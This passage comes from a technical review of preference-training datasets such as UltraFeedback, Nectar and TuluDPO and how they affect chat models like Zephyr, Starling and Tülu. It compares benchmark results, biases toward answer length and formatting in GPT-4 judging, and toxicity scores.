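| Claude 2 | 8.06 | 91.36 | 78.5 |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher than Starling on MT-Bench. But training on Nectar added just 0.28 points, and Starling already had most of its lead over other 7B models before preference training. The chat scores also measure little of a model's knowledge. Starling is level with Claude 2 in the first two columns but almost 15 points behind on MMLU.

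In early 2024, Zhu, Frick and colleagues released a successor, *Starling-LM-7B-beta*, a newer version of OpenChat trained with PPO against the larger, 34-billion-parameter reward model. It scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, 0.03 more than the first Starling. The better reward model may have helped more than this small gain suggests, since an MT-Bench score averages only 160 grades.

### Large gains in chat, small ones in knowledge

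In all the releases with before-and-after scores, AlpacaEval rises by 3 to 11 points, while MMLU or a comparable average moves by about one point or less. Djuhera and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned on Tülu data and then trained on UltraFeedback with DPO. MMLU rose from 72.4 to 73.3, and the graduate-level science test GPQA stayed at 31.0, changing only in the second decimal place.

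This is roughly what one should expect from preference labels. A pair may contain a correct fact, but the training signal applies to the whole answer, and much of the difference between a good answer and a mediocre one is completeness, organization and attention to the request. None of these qualities count on MMLU, which is multiple choice. Cui and colleagues point out that OpenAI had seen the same pattern with human feedback, so it doesn't count against GPT-4 as a labeler. It does mean that the labels passed on GPT-4's preferences about answers much more than its knowledge.

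A sample conversation from the Zephyr paper, which Tunstall and colleagues say they hand-picked, illustrates the difference. A startup invests $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next. The model fine-tuned only on UltraChat gives the total as $16,000, while the DPO model lays out both amounts and correctly gets $12,000. When asked about a third year at half the previous amount, the DPO model correctly finds $2,000, but then lists all three amounts and gives their total as $12,000 instead of $14,000. Its answer is well organized and relevant, but the arithmetic error is typical of 7B models from 2023.

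### GPT-4 as labeler and judge

These results are weakened by GPT-4's double role, since it wrote the labels and also judged both chat benchmarks. If it overrates some kind of answer, such as long ones with numbered lists, a model trained on its labels learns to write such answers, and GPT-4 overrates them again in the test. The measured gain would then include this bias, and readers couldn't tell from the score how much of the gain was due to it. UltraLM is an extreme case, because PPO trained it directly to maximize the score from a reward model that had learned to imitate GPT-4.

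Tunstall and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is its use of GPT-4 as a judge, which is known to favor models distilled from it and verbose answers that may be wrong. But there were few alternatives, and *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) observes that many papers on preference training in this period relied mainly or entirely on benchmarks with a language model as judge.

The same model's score could change with the version of GPT-4 used as the judge. Ivison and colleagues used the June 2023 version, whereas AlpacaEval itself did not specify a fixed version at the time. They measured Zephyr at 86.3% instead of 90.6%, though they may also have generated the responses differently. The 4.3-point difference is five times the difference between Zephyr and Notus, Argilla's model trained on repaired pairs.

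### Evidence that does not rest on GPT-4

IFEval needs no judge, because a program can check whether a response follows its instructions, such as a minimum number of words. In the experiment by Djuhera and colleagues, DPO with UltraFeedback raised the IFEval score from 68.1 to 75.7. A judge's preferences can't explain this gain, so at least part of the improvement in following instructions is real.

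For UltraLM-13B-PPO there is a direct comparison with people, the students' verdicts on 266 pairs. Their average win rate for the model was close to GPT-4's (64.3% against 67.3%), but the ties and losses show how differently they saw it on UltraChat, where the percentages imply a sample of 82 pairs:

| Judge | Evol-Instruct: win / tie / loss (%) | UltraChat: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.1 / 8.8 / 34.1 | 61.0 / 17.1 / 21.9 |
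| Students | 68.1 / 17.6 / 14.3 | 46.3 / 19.5 / 34.1 |

The students still preferred the model to GPT-3.5 Turbo on UltraChat, by 12 points, but GPT-4 had given UltraLM an 11-point lead on this set before any PPO. So the 27-point rise in wins, the largest in the study, has the weakest human support. This doesn't rule out an improvement that people would have seen, because the students judged only the trained model, and 82 pairs leave a margin of error of about 11 points on the win rate.

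Chatbot Arena offers far more votes. A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the choice (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Polyrating* (2024) gives several of the models discussed here ratings that were probably fitted to these votes.

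| Model | Rating | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 1097 | 92.66 | 6.86 |
| Starling-LM-7B-alpha | 1093 | 91.99 | 8.09 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 1057 | 90.60 | 7.34 |

On Arena's usual scale, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of the time, so Arena voters rated Zephyr modestly below the 70B Llama model, while MT-Bench had rated it clearly above. Starling and Llama are level on Arena, although Starling scored 1.2 points higher on MT-Bench. These are good results for two 7B models. They also suggest that MT-Bench overstates the quality of the models trained on GPT-4's labels relative to Llama, which Meta trained on human labels. AlpacaEval, which uses the same judge as MT-Bench, ranks all three models in the same order as Arena voters did.

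Three models are too few to show which benchmark is better, and the match on AlpacaEval may be luck. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studied benchmarks that, like AlpacaEval, compare every model with one reference model. For newer models, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.43 to 0.53 with Arena's across various choices of reference, which means the two rankings put about three-quarters of all pairs of models in the same order. An AI judge's ranking is therefore informative about what people like, but there are many exceptions.

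Ivison and colleagues (2024) write that the largest Tülu 2 model was also state of the art on Chatbot Arena, presumably among open models. But the ratings for these models don't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the starting model, which would require, for instance, votes on Zephyr before DPO.

Starling has done better than Zephyr in later automatic tests. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) has language models judge one another, so the scores don't depend on a single judge. Averaged over nine areas, Starling alpha scored 42.0 and Starling beta 52.3, though their MT-Bench scores were close. Zephyr scored 14.6, below Llama 2 Chat 7B (20.4) and SmolLM2 (29.8), a newer model with only 1.7 billion parameters. Zephyr and Starling were both built from Mistral 7B using GPT-4's preferences, so neither the base model nor the source of the preferences can explain the gap. Two possible explanations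 are OpenChat's fine-tuning and Starling's use of a separate reward model.

### Longer answers

DPO increased the average length of all three Tülu 2 models' responses on AlpacaEval, by 15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B. The cause may well be UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses tend to be longer.

Longer answers are unlikely to explain the whole rise in win rates. The 7B model's answers grew the least and its win rate rose the most, although it also had the most room to improve. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 91.2% with answers of about 1,090 characters, shorter than those of any Tülu model after DPO.

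Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 characters, nearly twice as long as the 7B Tülu model's. The two models were trained on the same preference corpus with almost the same DPO settings, so UltraFeedback alone can't explain the difference. A plausible cause is the fine-tuning data, which for Zephyr was UltraChat alone. Lambert writes that his team noticed Tülu's brevity at once but did not understand it well enough to explain it in the paper. The Starling developers warn that their model can be verbose in rare cases, and recommend a temperature of 0 to make this rarer.

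AlpacaEval's maintainers later introduced a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model if its answers were as long as the reference model's. The release documents for Zephyr, Tülu 2, UltraLM and Starling include only raw win rates, so readers have to account for answer length themselves. When two models have the same raw win rate, the one with shorter answers is probably better.

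Human votes don't fully solve this problem. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that human evaluators, like GPT-4, favor lists, bold text, links and emojis, and that exploiting this preference can raise a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena as well as on AlpacaEval. So when people and GPT-4 agree about Starling, some of that agreement may be about formatting.

### Safety

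Tunstall and colleagues state that they trained Zephyr for helpfulness and did not consider safety. In one of their samples, a prompt asked for a scam text message, and Zephyr wrote one that promised a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added a disclaimer that the message was fake and for educational purposes. Before DPO, the model had written a similar scam without the disclaimer.

ToxiGen is a broader measurement that uses prompts designed to draw out hateful statements about particular groups and a trained classifier to count the toxic responses. The results below come from the Tülu 2 paper.

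| Model | Toxic responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 64.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B, before DPO | 7.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B, after DPO | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 |

Training on UltraFeedback made the Tülu model less toxic, and the two larger sizes also improved slightly from an already low rate. So the corpus alone doesn't make a model toxic. Lambert attributes Zephyr's result to data filtering that removed replies in which an assistant refuses or says it has no feelings. The difference in base models may also matter. Training on UltraFeedback seems to preserve the caution a model already has, but it won't add much to a model that lacks it, because the corpus has no safety ratings.

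Lambert thinks that a rate under 0.5% almost certainly means too much filtering, and that developers can release the weights of a model with a higher rate as long as they add suitable filters to any chat service built on it.

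## Controlled comparisons with other preference data

Several teams have trained the same model in the same way on different preference corpora, which allows a comparison that the scores of released models such as Zephyr and Starling can't provide. These experiments show which corpus produced the best model, but usually not why, because the corpora differ in prompts, responses, size and labels all at once. A few experiments change only one or two of these factors.

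### Fourteen datasets, one model

In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues published the broadest comparison of that period. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO for three epochs on each of 14 datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they tried both of its scoring rules. The average covers six benchmark categories, and the last column leaves out safety.

| Preference data | Source of judgments | Pairs | Average | Without safety |
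|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, aspect mean | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| Orca pairs | AI | 12,859 | 57.2 | 50.5 |
| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
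| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
| SHP-2 | Website votes | 500,000 | 56.9 | 50.2 |
| PRM800K | People | 6,949 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| None (starting model) | – | 0 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | People | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

UltraFeedback ranked first under both scoring rules, followed by Nectar. Ivison and colleagues conclude that synthetic data works best, especially when the judge rates several aspects separately. HelpSteer's results also support rating aspects separately, since its human raters did so and it matched HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth as many pairs.

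The table is weaker evidence that GPT-4's labels are better than people's. The two Chatbot Arena sets come last only because the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 and 58.1. In the other five categories, about 20,000 human votes from 2023 did nearly as well as Nectar's 180,000 AI-ranked pairs. About 80% of Nectar's total gain also comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions Nectar contains.

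AlpacaFarm offers the closest comparison between human and AI labels because both of its datasets come from the same project. Training on the GPT-4 version gave a score 0.7 points higher, but that version has twice as many pairs. In an earlier evaluation by Dubois and colleagues, people judged models trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels to be better than those trained on its AI labels.

No dataset changed the factuality score by as much as one point. UltraFeedback's gains came mainly from TruthfulQA and instruction-following.

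### PPO and better reward models

Ivison and colleagues then cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and compared DPO with PPO. For PPO, they trained a reward model on each dataset and used prompts from the same dataset.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, aspect mean | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 (20,465 pairs) | 54.7 | 55.9 |

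With DPO, UltraFeedback led Nectar by 1.8 points, and by 2.6 points when the datasets were the same size. With PPO, the lead at equal size was 3.5 points. The number of pairs therefore can't explain the lead.

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It helped most with coding, safety and reasoning, perhaps because the PPO models more often worked through problems step by step. But PPO required much more compute. When Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) later ran both methods on the same data in *Tülu 3*, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

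A better reward model should improve PPO further, so Ivison and colleagues tried increasing the reward model's size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters and expanding its training mix to 259,851 pairs from UltraFeedback, Nectar and four other datasets. The best-of-16 column shows how much each reward model improved the starting model's score on tasks with written answers. The last three columns show results after PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts.

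| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Training the smaller reward model on the mix instead of UltraFeedback alone raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the chat model trained against it got slightly worse. The larger UltraFeedback reward model produced the best chat model, though its advantage over the smaller UltraFeedback model was only 0.6 points, mostly from grade-school math. At both sizes, PPO worked better with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone than with one trained on the mix. The choice of prompts may have favored UltraFeedback, but it also stayed ahead when Ivison and colleagues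 added math and coding prompts.

With longer PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept improving, but scores on GSM8K and IFEval, which don't depend on a judge's preferences, started to fall.

### Five corpora in 2025

Djuhera and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in November 2025 with newer models and data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same instruction data, then ran DPO on each of five corpora. They averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks, none of which uses GPT-4 as a judge.

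| Preference data | Approximate size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 44,000 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,700 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

TuluDPO is the preference mix for Tülu 3. ORPO is a collection of high-scoring pairs from several sources, named after the training method it was made for. HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, had produced excellent reward models but improved chat models only slightly in this comparison.

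UltraFeedback still improved both models, but it no longer led, partly because it contains little math. Math problems make up 3.6% of its prompts, compared with 17% in TuluDPO and 29% in ORPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, UltraFeedback raised Llama's score from 12.1 to 18.8, while ORPO raised it to 20.4 and TuluDPO to 22.7. UltraFeedback would compare more favorably on a benchmark average with more chat and less math.

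The Llama results also qualify the evidence that training on UltraFeedback improves instruction-following. After this training, Qwen's IFEval score rose, but Llama's fell by 0.9 points. Llama started with a higher score than Qwen but still had room to improve, since training on TuluDPO raised it from 72.5 to 80.4.

Djuhera and colleagues also trained six other open models, with one to eight billion parameters. All six scored highest on average with TuluDPO, out of the five corpora compared. It's unclear whether UltraFeedback or ORPO came second, because their averages are swapped between the summary table and the detailed tables. The discrepancy matters most for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, because UltraFeedback either raised its average from 46.6 to 49.6 or lowered it to 45.7.

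The rankings are weak evidence of who labels best, because the datasets also differ in other ways. TuluDPO is more than four times the size of UltraFeedback, its responses come from newer models, and a newer version of GPT-4 judged many of them. It also contains UltraFeedback prompts. Size affects how much training a model gets. With one pass through the data and 128 pairs per update, TuluDPO provides about 2,100 updates, UltraFeedback under 500 and HelpSteer2 about 80. HelpSteer2 might have done better with more passes.

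### The same corpus with other settings

Lambert and colleagues showed how much such settings can matter when they trained an early version of Tülu 3 on UltraFeedback with several algorithms. The model averaged 55.7 before this training. Standard DPO with Zephyr's settings lowered the average to 55.2, two PPO runs reached 54.5 and 55.5, and SimPO reached at most 52.9.

Only length-normalized DPO produced an improvement. This version divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the response in tokens, written |y|:

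loss = −log σ( (β/|y_chosen|) log(π(y_chosen) / π_ref(y_chosen)) − (β/|y_rejected|) log(π(y_rejected) / π_ref(y_rejected)) )

In standard DPO, a long response can build up a large ratio from many small changes in probability. Dividing by length makes the ratio an average per token, which should weaken the incentive to prefer long answers. The best run scored 57.3, and the worst run with the same formula scored 46.8. This 10.5-point range, from one model and one corpus, is slightly larger than the 9.5-point range across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared.

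Djuhera and colleagues used the length-normalized version for every corpus, which makes their comparison consistent. But for Llama and Qwen they took the settings from Tülu 3, and those settings may suit some corpora better than others.

### Dropping disputed pairs

The reward model FsfairX's scores did not match 20 to 30% of UltraFeedback's labels. To test whether those pairs do harm, Djuhera and colleagues retrained the same models without them.

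| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| UltraFeedback without disputed pairs | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO without disputed pairs | 54.9 | 60.5 |

Removing roughly a quarter of UltraFeedback's pairs more than doubled its benefit for Llama. This is some of the best evidence that its labels limit a chat model's performance, because the remaining prompts and responses are unchanged. It doesn't prove that the labels on the removed pairs were wrong, since many of those pairs may have been close calls. Swapping their labels instead of deleting them would have been a sharper test.

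The gain is also uneven. More than half of Llama's improvement comes from two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HumanEval, a programming test on which 6.7 points amount to 11 problems. Qwen's average rose by only about 0.65 points. But filtering helped all five corpora on both models, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues combined this filter with others to build a new corpus, UltraMix, from all five. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, had labeled every prompt for quality, difficulty and topic, and FsfairX had scored every response. The recipe was:

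1. Keep pairs with a prompt rated good or excellent, a difficulty above "very easy", and a chosen response that FsfairX scores above the rejected one.
2. Drop the quarter of each corpus whose chosen responses score lowest. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't dominate.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, keeping the version whose chosen response scores highest.
4. Add 17,000 pairs, mainly math and code.
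5. Add 3,000 pairs about factual questions and reasoning, accepting prompts of average quality if the chosen response scores well.

The resulting dataset has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Training on it raised Llama's score to 56.0 and Qwen's to 62.1, each more than two points above the score with TuluDPO. On the other six models, it beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

Training on the 170,000 pairs left after the first three steps achieved much less, with scores of 54.2 for Llama and 60.5 for Qwen, no better than TuluDPO without its disputed pairs. Djuhera and colleagues then chose additional pairs based on which benchmarks were lagging. Some of the final gain may therefore come from fitting the recipe to these benchmarks, and testing on new ones would give a fairer estimate.

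The last step added only 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the total, yet it raised Llama's average by 0.7 points and improved 13 of its 14 scores. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the gain to the broad benefits of instruction-following data. However, they report only one run per dataset, so the gain could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

The filters also interact in ways that are hard to explain. Applying only the preference-order check to all five corpora gave 51.7 on Llama, three points below TuluDPO with the same check, although the combined set should contain most of the same pairs.

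UltraFeedback supplies 4% of the final UltraMix, down from 15% in the first version, while TuluDPO supplies 81%. These shares understate UltraFeedback's influence because, when a prompt appears in both corpora, the third step tends to keep TuluDPO's newer responses, and the pair then counts as TuluDPO.

### New judges for the same responses

Lambert and colleagues had five language models judge the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a chat model on each set of judgments, so that only the labels differed between the training sets.

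| Judge | Average after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 |

The best and worst judges are 0.7 points apart. When Lambert and colleagues repeated an earlier stage of training with five random seeds, the 8B model's average varied by 0.3 points. The choice among these judges therefore matters little, and a freely downloadable model did as well as OpenAI's. Shen and colleagues similarly found that reward models lose little accuracy even when 30% of UltraFeedback's labels are reversed.

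The experiment did not include runs with UltraFeedback's original labels, human labels or random labels. A run with random labels would have shown how much of the score depends on the judge.

### New responses and new prompts

The responses in a preference dataset can matter more than the choice of judge, depending on the model being trained. Ivison and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's 17 models into three groups by average rating and used each group's responses to build a dataset of 10,000 prompts. Tülu 2 13B's score rose from 56.8 to 57.3 with the strongest group's responses, 58.1 with the middle group's and 57.5 with the weakest group's.

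The weakest group includes Alpaca-7B, Pythia and Falcon, so even its chosen responses were often poor. Such pairs can still improve a model, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. Ivison and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's decisions mattered more than the quality of the responses. But nearly all the net gain from the weakest group was on TruthfulQA.

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its responses and ratings. They drew four responses per prompt from an updated pool of 22 models. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on the original four aspects, and the one with the highest mean became the chosen response. The new version trained a better model than the original, as did rebuilt versions of HelpSteer2 and another existing dataset. Both the responses and the judge changed, but since the choice of judge made so little difference,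 the newer responses probably account for most of the improvement.

The full Tülu 3 mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the gap is wider for the larger model because most of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the one being trained. The mix is also several times larger and covers more skills, so the comparison doesn't confirm their explanation.

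New prompts help more than additional pairs from the same prompts. Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by recombining its four responses per prompt. The largest version did about as well as the smallest, with slight losses on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. Adding unique prompts to another dataset, however, brought clear gains. UltraFeedback's 340,000 comparisons are therefore much less useful for DPO than one would expect from their number.

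Variety among prompts also helps. Ivison and colleagues trained on each of UltraFeedback's six prompt sources separately, and the average scores ranged from 56.7 for TruthfulQA to 58.9 for FLAN, all below the 61.0 for the whole corpus. FLAN did best on truthfulness, ShareGPT on instruction-following and UltraChat on reasoning. The sources differ greatly in size, so these scores don't show which prompts help most per pair.

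### The model's own responses

UltraFeedback's pairs are off-policy for nearly every model that trains on them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compared them with on-policy pairs, for which the model in training wrote both responses. The same judge, PairRM, labeled both kinds. The study used Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version of Zephyr before DPO, and Microsoft's small Phi-2. It trained each for one or two rounds and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

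| Responses used for training | Llama 3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback's | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| The model's own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback's twice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback's, then its own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Its own, then UltraFeedback's | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| Its own twice | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 improved three times as much when trained on its own responses as when trained on UltraFeedback's, and a second round with UltraFeedback's added almost nothing. Zephyr at first gained more from UltraFeedback's responses (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6 points), but after a round on UltraFeedback, it gained more from its own. Phi-2 barely improved with either.

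The study proposes two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers and later needs high-quality ones to refine its answers. Most of the results also fit a simpler explanation, that a model learns more from whichever source has the better responses. UltraFeedback's responses were probably better than Zephyr's before DPO, but no better than those of Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had already trained extensively. Both explanations suggest that UltraFeedback is most useful for a model that has had little preference training.

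These results come from one benchmark with an AI judge, and Phi-2's scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. But Tülu 3 gives some independent support. Lambert and colleagues compared pairs written entirely by other models with pairs in which one response came from the model in training. Including the model's own responses gave better results across a range of benchmarks. Only one response in each of those pairs was "on-policy", so the other still added variety.

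### Use in later recipes

Tülu 3 shows that UltraFeedback has lasted as a source of prompts and as a method. After cleaning, 41,635 of its prompts went into the preference mixes, making up 15% of the pairs for the 8B model and 12% for the 70B model. Tülu 3 dropped the original responses and GPT-4 ratings but kept the method of sampling four responses and rating them on four aspects. The same method produced the rest of the mix, apart from some pairs built to teach precise instruction-following.

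Djuhera and colleagues describe open preference corpora as essential to many open models, such as Tülu 3 and the small models SmolLM2 and SmolLM3. Researchers also still use UltraFeedback's original responses as a standard test bed. Lambert and colleagues did so when choosing an algorithm and a judge, though their final recipe replaced those responses.

Nectar appears less often in this research. Ivison and colleagues included it in their reward model mix in 2024, but it is not in the final Tülu 3 mixes. Djuhera and colleagues chose their five corpora based on how often each appears in papers and dataset collections, and Nectar was not among them.
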